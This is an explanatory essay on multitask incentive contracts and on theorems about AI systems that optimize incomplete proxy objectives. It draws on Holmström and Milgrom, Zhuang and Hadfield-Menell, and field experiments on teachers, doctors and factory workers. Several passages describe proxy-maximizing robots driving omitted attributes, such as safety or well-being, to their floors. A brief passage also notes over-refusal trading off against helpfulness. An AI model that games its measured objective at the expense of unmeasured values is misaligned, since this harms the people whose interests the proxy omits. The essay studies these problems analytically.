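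This supports a fixed salary only if the school must have both kinds of teaching. A principal who values basic skills highly enough might accept less of the other kind of teaching, and Dee and Jacob found gains in younger children's mathematics after the No Child Left Behind Act. Teaching one skill may also make the other easier to teach, in which case Holmström and Milgrom's equation (7) allows a larger bonus.

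Some teachers responded to the tests by cheating. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating. Holmström describes a much larger case in Atlanta, which he attributes to the No Child Left Behind Act. Investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Eleven teachers were convicted of racketeering in 2015. Cheating raises scores without teaching anyone anything, so George Baker's work on distorted performance measures describes it better than a model in which teachers divide their time between two useful tasks. Holmström considers teaching to the test a more important issue than cheating in the debate over test-based pay.

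### What the principal knows

The principal in the multitask model knows a great deal. She knows what she values, how costly each task is to the agent and how accurate her measures are. She therefore knows what her contract omits, and Holmström notes that she can forecast the agent's behaviour even though she cannot observe his effort. She sets α after making this forecast, and zero is always one of her options. If S(α) is the surplus from a given set of rates, then

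max S(α) ≥ S(0)

The principal's best contract is therefore at least as good for her as one with no incentive. She can set the salary just high enough for the agent to accept, so any increase in the surplus goes to her. In the contractor example, the omission costs her the $625 she would gain if she could measure care, but she would not knowingly choose a contract that leaves her with less than the $2,000 she gets by paying a fixed wage.

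This guarantee holds only if the principal chooses the right rates. A homeowner who believes only timeliness matters will offer the bonus and get the worthless job. Even knowing what is missing may not be enough. BP's managers presumably knew that safety mattered, but Holmström thinks that pressure on the company's exploration arm for measurable results probably contributed to the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

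AI designers often do not know what they have left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a designer who thinks of fetching coffee as one task, when the robot must also avoid harming people in the break room. She has no reason to weaken the reward for coffee, because as far as she knows nothing competes with it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer cannot list everything she values. She expects the proxy to rise but cannot otherwise predict how the robot will behave. The equivalent of a zero incentive would be to leave the world as it was, but she would need that prediction to know when to do so.

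Weakening the reward is also less straightforward for a machine. Halving a contractor's bonus makes him work less because he weighs the money against his fatigue. A system that only maximizes its reward, with nothing like fatigue to weigh against it, makes the same choices if its designer halves every reward, because the ranking of its options doesn't change. A weaker reward changes the system's behaviour only if the system has something else to weigh it against, such as a second reward or the goals that Wang and Huang's agent has absorbed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a self-driving car whose designer can reliably reward speed but has only an unreliable reward for making room for other drivers. She may have to reward speed less than she could so that the reward for cooperation has some effect.

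## When measured and unmeasured attributes compete and when they help each other

Weakening the reward for measured work protects unmeasured work only if the two compete. A teacher who spends an extra hour on spelling has an hour less for essays, but pupils who can spell may find essays easier to write. If the gain from better spelling outweighs the loss of time, a bonus for spelling improves the essays too, and leaving essays out of the bonus does little harm.

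### The cross-term in the best reward

Holmström and Milgrom work out the best bonus for a teacher whose school can test basic skills (task 1) but not higher-order thinking (task 2). They start from their general formula, equation (5), and make the variance of the second measure infinite. The result is their equation (7):

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The cross-term C₁₂ is the amount by which one more unit of effort on basic skills raises the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking. It is positive when the tasks compete for the teacher's time or energy, and negative when work on one makes the other easier, which makes them complements in production. If it is zero, the equation reduces to the single-task formula.

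The teacher earns nothing extra for teaching higher-order thinking, so she teaches it only until another unit would become a burden. If an extra unit of basic teaching brings that point closer, she cuts higher-order teaching by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, each worth B₂ to the school. The numerator is therefore the value of one more unit of basic teaching minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. When C₁₂ is negative, extra basic teaching leads her to do more higher-order teaching, so the best bonus is larger.

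If the displaced teaching is worth more than the basic teaching that replaces it, the formula gives a negative bonus, which penalizes good test results. If the teacher could avoid the penalty by letting results slip without any loss to herself, the school would do best to offer no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom point out that this can happen even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

### Two tasks and one reward

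Suppose an agent's cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂, where c is the cross-term and lies between −1 and 1. The principal pays him a for each unit of task 1. She pays nothing for task 2, but he gets satisfaction from it worth 1 a unit. He therefore maximizes

a·t₁ + t₂ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − c·t₁t₂

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives a = t₁ + c·t₂ and 1 = t₂ + c·t₁, and solving these gives

t₁ = (a − c) / (1 − c²)

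t₂ = (1 − c·a) / (1 − c²)

In the second formula, the reward a is always multiplied by c, so the sign of c determines whether a higher reward reduces or increases the unpaid work. The last two columns of the table give the value of the work to the principal, before subtracting pay, under two assumptions about her preferences.

| c | Reward a | t₁ (measured) | t₂ (unmeasured) | Value if t₁ + t₂ | Value if t₁ × t₂ |
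|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3 | 2.22 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 6 | 8.89 |

When c is 0.5, raising the reward for measured work from 0.5 to 2 reduces the unmeasured work to zero. When c is −0.5, the same increase raises unmeasured work from 1.67 to 2.67, although the principal still pays nothing for it.

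Equation (7) gives the best reward in this example. If a unit of either task is worth 2 to the principal and her measure has no error, she should pay 2 − 2c per unit of task 1. The best payment is therefore 1 when c is 0.5, 2 when the tasks are independent (c is 0), and 3 when c is −0.5. In the last case she pays more for task 1 than it is worth to her, because the payment also leads the agent to do more unpaid work on task 2.

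Competition between tasks can call for a stronger reward. The denominator of equation (7) contains the square of the cross-term, so a link of either sign makes the agent respond more strongly to pay. A given increase in effort then exposes him to less risk. If a unit of task 1 is worth 2, a unit of task 2 is worth 0.1 and rσ₁² equals 1, the best reward rises from 1 when c is zero to 1.11 when c is 0.5.

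The direction can also change when the agent keeps the proceeds of the second task. *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice* (Slade, 1996) studies contracts between oil companies and their service stations in Vancouver. In its model, a station operator keeps all the returns from a second business, and the reward for selling petrol should be weaker when the two businesses complement each other more. One reason is that if the second business does badly whenever petrol sales fall, a commission on petrol adds to a risk the operator already bears. *Incentive and Strategic Contracting* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2013) reports that the contracts fit this prediction. Car repairs complement petrol sales less than a convenience store does, and operators with repair shops had stronger incentives to sell petrol.

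### Complements in value

In the last column of the table, each task is worthless without the other. The tasks are complements in value, meaning that more of one makes the other worth more to the principal. This does not make either task easier for the agent, so it gives the agent no reason to do the unmeasured one.

Complementarity in value therefore makes the omission more harmful when the tasks compete for effort. With c at 0.5, raising the reward from 1 to 2 increases the value of the work from 1.33 to 2 if the two tasks add up, but reduces it from 0.44 to zero if they multiply. With c at −0.5, complementarity benefits the principal, and the same change more than doubles the value if the tasks multiply.

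The home contractor's care and punctuality are an extreme case of tasks that compete for the agent's effort but make each other more valuable to the principal. Holmström and Milgrom's equation (5) explicitly includes interactions between tasks in the agent's costs, but interactions in the principal's benefits enter only through the marginal benefits B₁ and B₂.

A principal who can observe both tasks can correct for this. *Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) studies activities that compete for the agent's effort but are complements for the principal. The best pay scheme in its model gives large rewards only for success on several dimensions together, so that the agent sees the activities as complements too. The homeowner can't use this scheme because she can't measure care, and so can't withhold the bonus from a contractor who was prompt but careless.

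### Why attributes always compete in the AI theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no complements in production, meaning that raising one attribute never frees capacity for another. A state s is feasible if K(s) ≤ 0, where K is a function that rises strictly with every attribute. Every attribute therefore uses some of the same limited capacity, as revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being all did in their ranking example. Lowering any one attribute of a feasible state keeps the state feasible and frees some capacity, as long as that attribute stays above its floor.

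The first step of their argument uses this spare capacity. Suppose an agent has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute is still above its floor. The agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed capacity to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it has not finished optimizing. The omitted attribute must therefore end at its floor.

A factory gives a simple case that their constraint rules out. The factory has a budget of 100 to divide between production and its workers' health. If it spends y on health, it has 100 − y left for production, and each unit of that yields 1 + y/50 units of output because healthier people work better. Output is

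x = (100 − y)(1 + y/50) = 100 + y − y²/50

which reaches its highest level, 112.5, when y is 25. A manager whose bonus depends only on output will spend 25 on health. He cannot keep output at 112.5 and spend nothing on health, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint would allow it.

One defence of the model's assumption is that nobody who values both health and output would choose to spend less than 25, since spending more would increase both. Above 25, the two do compete, as the model assumes. But the manager also stops cutting at 25, rather than at the floor of zero, because further cuts would reduce output.

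The difference matters later in their paper, where they consider an "efficient" robot that wastes no resources. They show that this robot never raises an omitted attribute, because it could always return the attribute to its starting level without lowering the proxy. By contrast, if the factory were spending 10 on health, the manager would raise that to 25, and he could not reverse the increase without losing output.

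Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a set of sufficient conditions for unlimited losses. These conditions require utility to be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, so the worth of one attribute never depends on the level of another. This also excludes complements in value. Their general theorem doesn't need this restriction, but it needs the constraint that rules out the factory.

### Protection that lasts only while it pays

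The factory's manager looks after health because it helps him get something else. Even when this motive protects health, it does so only partly. If the principal values a unit of spending on health as much as a unit of output, her best choice is to spend 50 on health and produce 100, for a total of 150. The manager instead spends 25 and produces 112.5, for a total of 137.5.

Suppose someone then invents a machine that needs no workers and turns each unit of the budget into 1.2 units of output. The manager spends the whole budget on machines, produces 120 units and spends nothing on health. The principal's total falls from 137.5 to 120, although output has risen and the factory can still do everything it could before.

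A slightly worse machine would have had no effect. At 1.1 units of output per unit of budget, machines would produce 110, which is less than the workers' 112.5, and no mixture of the two would produce more than workers alone. Health spending stays at 25 until a machine's yield passes 1.125, when the manager switches entirely to machines.

The principal could see in the factory's records that output rose as health spending increased towards 25, and become too confident that output is a good proxy for health. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns more generally that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in past data does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target. It also rejects the claim that stronger optimization always harms the target, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. In the factory, only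 the available choices changed, while the measure and the manager's determination stayed the same.

Real firms usually replace workers one task at a time. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm that can assign each task to machines or to workers, who know more than the firm about which tasks they prefer. When this information gap is small, automating one task lowers the marginal cost of the others and reduces the surplus that workers generate. If a firm looks after its workers only for the sake of that surplus, its reason to do so would therefore weaken long before it had replaced them all.

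Similarly, a shop that cares only about sales still has to earn customers' trust by keeping its promises, as long as dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere and new ones are expensive to find. If cheap advertising brings in a steady supply of new customers, or existing customers become unable to leave, honesty may no longer be profitable. Christiano's companies change in a similar way when manipulating customers becomes an easier way to make money than serving them.

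Protection can also fail because the agent doesn't expect to be there when the damage matters. A worker on piece rates needs a machine that runs, but he may not care about its condition after he leaves. Holmström and Milgrom warn that piece rates may lead workers to neglect or abuse shared equipment even if the employer monitors output quality. They predict that a worker who owned the machine might instead use it too cautiously, and so should get a stronger reward for output than an employee.

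### Linked characteristics in AI output

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models a designer who prompts several copies of one language model and combines their answers. Each answer has several characteristics, some undesirable, and the model's limitations prevent it from producing every combination of them. Through prompts, the designer can reward only broad features, each of which mixes several characteristics.

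In one example, x₁ and x₂ are undesirable and x₃ is desirable. The designer can reward two features, which rise with x₁ + 0.2x₃ and x₂ + 0.2x₃. Suppose the model can produce two units in total. A unit of x₃ adds 0.2 to each sum, while splitting that unit equally between x₁ and x₂ adds 0.5 to each. A model that maximizes its reward will therefore produce no x₃, whichever feature the designer rewards.

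Suppose the model cannot produce undesirable characteristics without producing at least as much of the desirable one, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃. If the designer rewards the first feature, the model produces one unit of x₁ and one of x₃. The limitation protects x₃ just as the need for healthy workers protected health in the factory. A more capable model without this limitation would produce two units of x₁ and no x₃, which would serve the designer worse.

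The designer can improve on this by using two copies. One copy, rewarded for the first feature, produces x₁ and x₃, and the other produces x₂ and x₃. If she keeps only what their answers have in common, she gets x₃ alone. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan built a small test of this mechanism with language models but left the search for broader evidence to future work.

There is more evidence for limitations that work the other way, where a model cannot produce something desirable without also producing something undesirable. Research shows that models which refuse more toxic requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusing toxic requests therefore competes with answering harmless ones, and a developer who rewards only refusals should expect a less helpful model.

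Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan asked GPT-4o-mini for lists of research papers. Papers on blockchain often also concern cryptography or distributed systems, so the model had trouble listing one topic without the others. They asked for one list that excluded distributed systems and another that excluded cryptography, then kept the papers on both lists. About 67 percent of these were on blockchain and 22 percent on distributed systems. The closest single-prompt result had the same share on blockchain but 39 percent on distributed systems. The prompts named the unwanted topics, which a designer can do only for attributes she already knows about.

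## Field experiments on unmeasured work

To find out whether a bonus harms unmeasured work, researchers have to measure that work themselves, preferably without the workers noticing. Workers who know they are being checked may take care to protect their reputation, even when their pay doesn't depend on the unmeasured work. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) suggests this as one reason earlier tests of the multitask model found mixed and mostly small effects.

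### Work that nobody checks

Hong and colleagues ran their experiment in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers each worked alone on simple jobs, such as packing clocks or assembling alarm devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and kept no record of who had made them. Inspectors hired for the experiment secretly checked everything and traced each mistake to a worker.

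After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped conditions after about a day. The target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay.

Workers produced 16 percent more per hour with the bonus than with the encouraging letter alone, but they also made more mistakes. The defect rate, the share of all possible mistakes that workers made, averaged 0.9 percent at baseline, 1.2 percent after the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. The difference between the last two figures is only marginally significant (p = 0.06). A model that compares each worker with herself gives a clearer result, with a defect rate 72 percent higher under the bonus. Such proportional estimates are awkward because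 workers made no mistakes in a quarter of the hours, but Hong and colleagues found the same pattern using the defect rate itself.

The loss of quality came from workers normally paid a fixed hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29 percent and their defect rate by 97 percent. Workers who already earned piece rates produced only 3.7 percent more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit. Quantity and quality compete in their model, so these workers' quality may have slipped years earlier, when their factories first adopted piece rates. The experiment could not have detected that. The two groups also worked in different factories on different tasks, which may explain part of the contrast.

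Whether the work is observed seems to matter a great deal. Two of the researchers, Tanjim Hossain and John List, had offered bonuses in one of the same factories for tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor, in which an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse, but their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

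However, employers and regulators can rarely watch all the time. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* examines a central inspection of nursing homes. The homes respond strongly in several core aspects of care, but nearly all of these responses disappear as soon as the inspection ends. The omitted attribute is the quality of care on days without an inspection. The ratings still help distinguish better homes from worse ones, but they are a poor guide to any home's usual quality.

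### Publishing some measures of quality

Public reports can act like a bonus, because customers may respond to them. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) studied the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, which published American nursing homes' scores on some aspects of quality but not others. Scores improved on the reported aspects and worsened on the unreported ones, and demand became sensitive to the published scores. Lu found no evidence that homes had reduced the resources they put into quality, so they probably moved effort from one aspect of care to another.

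Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found that nonprofit homes responded to the initiative as much as for-profit homes did, and in the same direction, although one might expect them to protect the unreported aspects because they have no owners to enrich. The evidence on the initiative isn't unanimous. Another analysis, which used differences in when states started, found that the reports were generally unrelated to quality.

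### Paying doctors less for each service

If a strong reward draws effort away from unrewarded work, weakening the reward should bring some of that effort back. In 1999, the government of Quebec offered medical specialists a pay scheme that weakened such a reward. Most had earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. Under the new scheme, they could receive C$300 for each half-day in hospital, whether they spent it on patients, teaching or administration, plus fees that averaged 41 percent of the old ones.

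Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, followed 2,120 specialists from 1996 to 2000, of whom 423 switched to the new scheme. They estimated that switching reduced the volume of services by 6.15 percent and hours spent seeing patients by 2.57 percent, and increased time spent on teaching and administration by 7.9 percent. Time per service rose by just under 4 percent. The government had hoped that spending more time on each service would improve care.

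Time per service is a rough measure of quality. It rose because the number of services fell faster than the hours, and it includes time between patients. The count of services also leaves out those that earned no fee under the new scheme, such as most follow-up visits, and none of these measures shows whether patients became healthier.

Doctors also chose whether to switch, through unanimous votes in their hospital departments. Those who switched had already been providing about 15 percent fewer services than the others, so comparing the two groups directly would have exaggerated the effect. Dumont and colleagues instead compared each doctor's work before and after the reform. Their estimates apply to doctors who wanted the new scheme, and those who preferred to keep their fees might have reacted differently.

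The new scheme also had an omission, since its half-day payment did not cover research. Average research time fell from 4.7 to 3.6 hours a week among doctors who switched, but only from 3.1 to 3.0 among those who did not. These averages lack the adjustments used in the other estimates, but they are what one would expect if research competed for time with the activities that had just become better paid.

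### Bonuses that helped other subjects

The clearest evidence that improving one attribute can improve another comes from rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on each teacher's results, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school's results and 100 to no bonus. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in their pupils' average mathematics and language scores, excluding the first 5 points in the first year. The average bonus was about 3 percent of annual pay.

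After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in schools without bonuses. A gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. The gains extended to questions that tested familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar way, so simple drilling is an unlikely explanation.

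Muralidharan and Sundararaman then looked at how the bonus had raised scores in the other subjects. Pupils who had made unusual progress in mathematics and language also did better in science and social studies, and progress in language generally mattered more. After adjusting for this progress, the bonus schools scored almost the same as the others in these two subjects. In the second year, their adjusted science scores were about 0.05 standard deviations lower, a marginally significant difference. Some teachers may have spent a little less time on science, but better reading more than made up for it.

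Conditions in these schools made a large loss unlikely. A national survey had found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were actively teaching, so teachers had plenty of unused time. The bonus did not improve attendance, but teachers who were present worked harder. They resembled a contractor in the multitask model who would willingly work only a few hours without a bonus. In that case, the gain from the extra effort a bonus produces can outweigh the distortion it causes.

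Muralidharan and Sundararaman describe the distortion with two equations. A teacher spends t₁ hours on good teaching and t₂ on preparing pupils for the test. Leaving out luck, learning H and test performance P are

H = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂

P = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂

The harm from rewarding P depends on the ratio f₁/f₂, which compares how much pupils learn from an hour of each activity. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 1 unit of learning, and a bonus leads a teacher to replace 10 such hours with 15 hours of test preparation. Learning rises from 10 to 12 if an hour of preparation adds 0.8 units, but falls to 3 if it adds 0.2. Muralidharan and Sundararaman think the ratio may be close to one in India, where preparing for exams is already central to ordinary teaching.

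### Prizes that raised only the rewarded score

A similar experiment in Kenya gave a less encouraging result. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 schools. In half of them, teachers could win prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary, if pupils did well in district exams. In the second year, the score used to award prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the schools with prizes than in the others.

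About two-thirds of this gain came from more pupils sitting the exams. To discourage schools from getting rid of weak pupils, the organizers gave absent pupils very low marks, usually 15 out of 100, whereas guessing would earn about 25. Persuading a pupil to turn up therefore raised the school's score even if she had learned nothing. The drop-out rate did not change.

Scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations among pupils who took the exams. The researchers also arranged separate exams that were not tied to the prizes and, by the second year, were mostly not multiple choice. The estimated effect on these exams was −0.02, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.11. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but were no more likely to come to school or set homework, although three-quarters of those interviewed said they were setting more homework.

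Glewwe and colleagues found no measurable harm to broader learning. This may be partly because teachers held the sessions in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays, so they did not take time from ordinary lessons. Exam practice and broader learning appear to have been nearly independent in this setting, which corresponds to a cross-term close to zero in the formula for the contractor's or teacher's best bonus.

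It isn't clear why the Indian programme had wider benefits. Glewwe and colleagues mention differences in teacher training, tests and incentives. They suggest that a prize shared by a whole school may encourage easy ways of raising scores, while a strong individual reward may lead to better teaching. In India, individual bonuses did raise scores in the rewarded subjects more than school-wide bonuses after two years (0.28 against 0.15 standard deviations). Pupils taught under individual bonuses for five years scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies, so the benefit to unrewarded subjects lasted.

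### How large the losses were

| Study | Rewarded work | Other work | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, fixed-wage workers | Output up 29% | Defect rate up 97% | Competed |
| Hong and colleagues, piece-rate workers | Output up 3.7% | No clear change in defects | Unclear |
| Lu | Reported quality rose | Unreported quality fell | Competed |
| Dumont and colleagues, after a cut in fees | Services down 6.15% | Teaching and administration up 7.9% | Competed |
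| Muralidharan and Sundararaman | Mathematics up 0.27, language up 0.17 | Science up 0.11, social studies up 0.18 | Helped each other |
| Glewwe and colleagues | Prize-linked exams up 0.14 | Separate exams unchanged | Nearly independent |

Even where rewarded and unrewarded work competed for effort, the unrewarded work did not fall to its minimum. Factory workers on the bonus still avoided 98.4 percent of possible mistakes. In Quebec, specialists paid entirely through fees for each service had still been spending several hours a week on unpaid teaching and administration. The contractor in Holmström and Milgrom's proposition, who abandons care for any bonus, has no counterpart in these studies.

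A partial decline in quality can leave the principal better off. By a rough calculation from the average defect rates, a worker who would have completed 1,000 steps with 12 mistakes would complete about 1,162 with about 19 mistakes under the bonus. The factory gains roughly 155 correct steps and 7 mistakes. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, it comes out ahead unless one mistake costs more than about 20 correct steps are worth. A badly folded instruction sheet plausibly costs less than that, but this is less likely for a badly fitted circuit in an alarm, which was part of the same job in one of the factories.

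### Limits on what workers could do

The people in these experiments had reasons to do unrewarded work well. In Hong and colleagues' model, a worker without any bonus still takes some care because she is concerned for her employer or wants to avoid boredom. Teachers and doctors also work alongside colleagues who can see what they do. The experiments measured the effect of adding a bonus to these motives, so none shows what someone without such motives would do.

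The rewards were also moderate, and most did not last long. No experiment raised a bonus in steps to test whether quality levels off or keeps falling. The factory bonus lasted about a day, which gave workers little time to discover shortcuts. In Kenya, the effect on the scores used to award prizes grew from 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in the second year, after teachers had seen how the prizes worked. Brief trials may therefore underestimate how far people eventually go to raise the measure that is rewarded.

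Limited skill and outside supervision restricted how workers and teachers could raise their measured results. A factory worker can assemble clocks only so fast, and a teacher has only a few ways to raise scores without teaching, including cheating. In India, the researchers sent outside teams to run and mark the tests, but still disqualified teachers in two cases. In Kenya, teachers at one school colluded with the exam monitors. An agent that could find more such methods, or hide them better, might neglect unrewarded work much more.

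Researchers also can't detect harm to attributes they don't think to measure. The Indian tests covered science and social studies but not, for example, whether children enjoyed school. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. An experiment with 126 workers over a few days can reveal a change in the defect rate, but it is far too small to show whether a bonus makes a serious accident more likely.

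## The theorem on omitted attributes in AI objectives

The workers and teachers in these experiments had motives besides the bonus, and none of them raised the rewarded measure as far as it could go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead model a robot that has no goal except the proxy and keeps raising it indefinitely. They work out when this is bound to harm the person who set the goal.

### How the model works

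The state of the world is again a list of L attributes. The principal, whom Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the human, can change the state only through the robot. She gives the robot a proxy that depends on J of the attributes, where J < L. True utility U(s) and the proxy are both continuous, and each strictly increases with every attribute it depends on.

The robot cannot push attribute i below its floor, bᵢ, and it must keep to the limit on shared capacity, K(s) ≤ 0, where K is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own letter for this function is C.)

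The robot starts from some initial state and moves continuously through feasible states. Over time, the proxy approaches its highest feasible value, or rises without limit if there is none. The main results assume nothing else about the robot, so the human cannot tell in advance what route it will take, and the results hold for any optimization method that eventually succeeds.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

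By Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to a final state s*, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

The proof makes the earlier argument about spare capacity precise. If some omitted attribute k were above its floor in s*, the robot could lower it by a small amount ε and raise some attribute j in the proxy by a small amount δ without breaking the limit on K. The new state would have a higher proxy value than s*. But the robot's proxy value was approaching its feasible maximum, so no feasible state can have a higher proxy value than s*.

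This argument doesn't use true utility, so Theorem 1 shows which state the robot reaches, but not whether that state is bad for the human. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the result "may not even be suboptimal", and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case in which it is optimal. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If x and y each have a minimum of zero, the robot ends at (0, 5), with a true utility of 10. This is the best feasible state because each unit of budget adds more true utility when spent on y than on x.

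### A loss that grows as the floor drops

In other cases, the human minds a great deal. Let two attributes share a budget, s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, where zero is an ordinary level of each and negative numbers mean that things have got worse. True utility is

U(s) = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂)

Each additional unit of an attribute above zero adds less utility than the last, and each unit lost below zero reduces utility by about 2.7 times as much as the one before. The best feasible state is (0, 0), where true utility is −2.

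The human gives the robot s₁ as its proxy. The robot raises s₁ by lowering s₂ and stops only when s₂ reaches its floor.

| Floor of s₂ | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −2 |
| −1 | (1, −1) | −3.1 |
| −3 | (3, −3) | −20.1 |
| −5 | (5, −5) | −148.4 |
| −10 | (10, −10) | −22,026 |

The robot ends at the best state by accident when the floor is zero. With a floor of −5, the five-unit rise in s₁ raises utility by less than 1, while the fall in s₂ lowers it by about 147.

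Theorem 2 generalizes this pattern to any incomplete proxy, any attribute k that it omits, and any level of true utility u, however low. If the world satisfies a condition called compactness, then for each combination of these there is a number B such that, whenever the floor of k is below B, the robot eventually drives true utility down to u or lower. In the example, a floor below about −4.6 brings true utility under −100, and a floor below about −13.8 brings it under −1,000,000.

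The utility level must be chosen before the floor that produces it. If the floor of s₂ is already fixed at −3, the human loses about 18 compared with the best state and no more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell sometimes state the result more strongly, as when they write that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". That holds only if some omitted attribute has no floor. True utility rises with every attribute, so it can never be lower than when all the attributes are at their floors.

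### What compactness means

The condition is that, for every utility level u, the states with K(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set. In ordinary space, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and fits inside a large enough box. The functions in this model are continuous, so the set always includes its boundary and only needs to fit inside a box. The floors don't restrict this set, so it can include states below them that the budget allows.

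The example satisfies the condition. In every state where u is at least −20, both attributes are above about −3, because a lower value of either one would by itself reduce u by more than 20. The budget then keeps both attributes below about 3. These states therefore fit inside a box from about −3 to 3, and the same reasoning gives a larger box for any lower cutoff for u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put this loosely, saying that if someone changes the world too much in any direction, "it will be either infeasible or undesirable". This is a good guide when directions are straight lines and the set has a simple shape, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose that the capacity used and true utility both equal s₁³ + s₂. Every straight line then eventually leads to an infeasible or undesirable state. Yet the curve s₂ = −s₁³ continues forever through feasible states with a true utility of 0, the best available.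 A robot that maximizes s₁ can follow this curve as far as the floor of s₂ permits without reducing true utility.

The theorem follows from compactness. If we ignore the floor of the omitted attribute k, the feasible states worth at least u to the human form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot could lower k slightly and use the freed capacity to raise the proxy. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. If the floor of k is low enough to allow this step, the proxy's highest feasible value is greater than its value at any state worth at least u, and a robot that approaches that maximum must eventually enter states worth less than u.

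Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a robot can optimize completely while repeatedly returning to states worth at least u. This guarantees only that one such proxy exists, so other proxies may still lead to bad outcomes. In Neth's example, where true utility is x + 2y, the compactness condition fails and the proxy y serves the human perfectly. If the human had chosen x instead, the robot would have lowered y to its minimum. With a minimum of −100, it would have ended at (105, −100), where true utility is −95.

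### When each further gain is worth less

A plain sum is the simplest utility function that the theorem does not apply to. If the budget is still s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0 but true utility is s₁ + s₂, the robot still drives s₂ to its floor, but the human gains as much from s₁ as she loses from s₂. True utility is therefore 0, the highest feasible value, at both (5, −5) and (100, −100). The feasible states with utility of at least −1 form an infinite diagonal strip, so no box can contain them.

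The escape also requires the budget to be a straight line. Neth gives another example in which true utility is x + y but the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of x takes up more capacity than the last. The best state has both attributes at about 3.3, for a utility of 6.6. If the proxy is x and the floor of y is zero, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Lowering the floor of y to −10 would raise x only to 4.32, and utility would fall to −5.7.

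Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine diminishing value and rising cost in a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂K/∂sᵢ)

This is the true utility that the human gains from one more unit of capacity spent on attribute i. Their Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

1. The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
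2. U and K are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms with one attribute apiece.
3. One more unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of capacity, η > 0.

Suppose the robot keeps moving capacity from an omitted attribute to one in the proxy. By the first condition, the gain per unit of capacity eventually drops below some number b, while the loss per unit stays above a larger number a. From then on, every unit moved lowers the human's utility by at least a − b. The third condition ensures that the robot keeps moving capacity at a steady rate as the attributes change, so the losses add up without limit. In the exponential example, sensitivity is e^(−sᵢ). At (3, −3), a further small shift gains about 0.05 per unit through s₁ and loses about 20 through s₂. With the plain sum, sensitivity is 1 everywhere, so the first condition fails.

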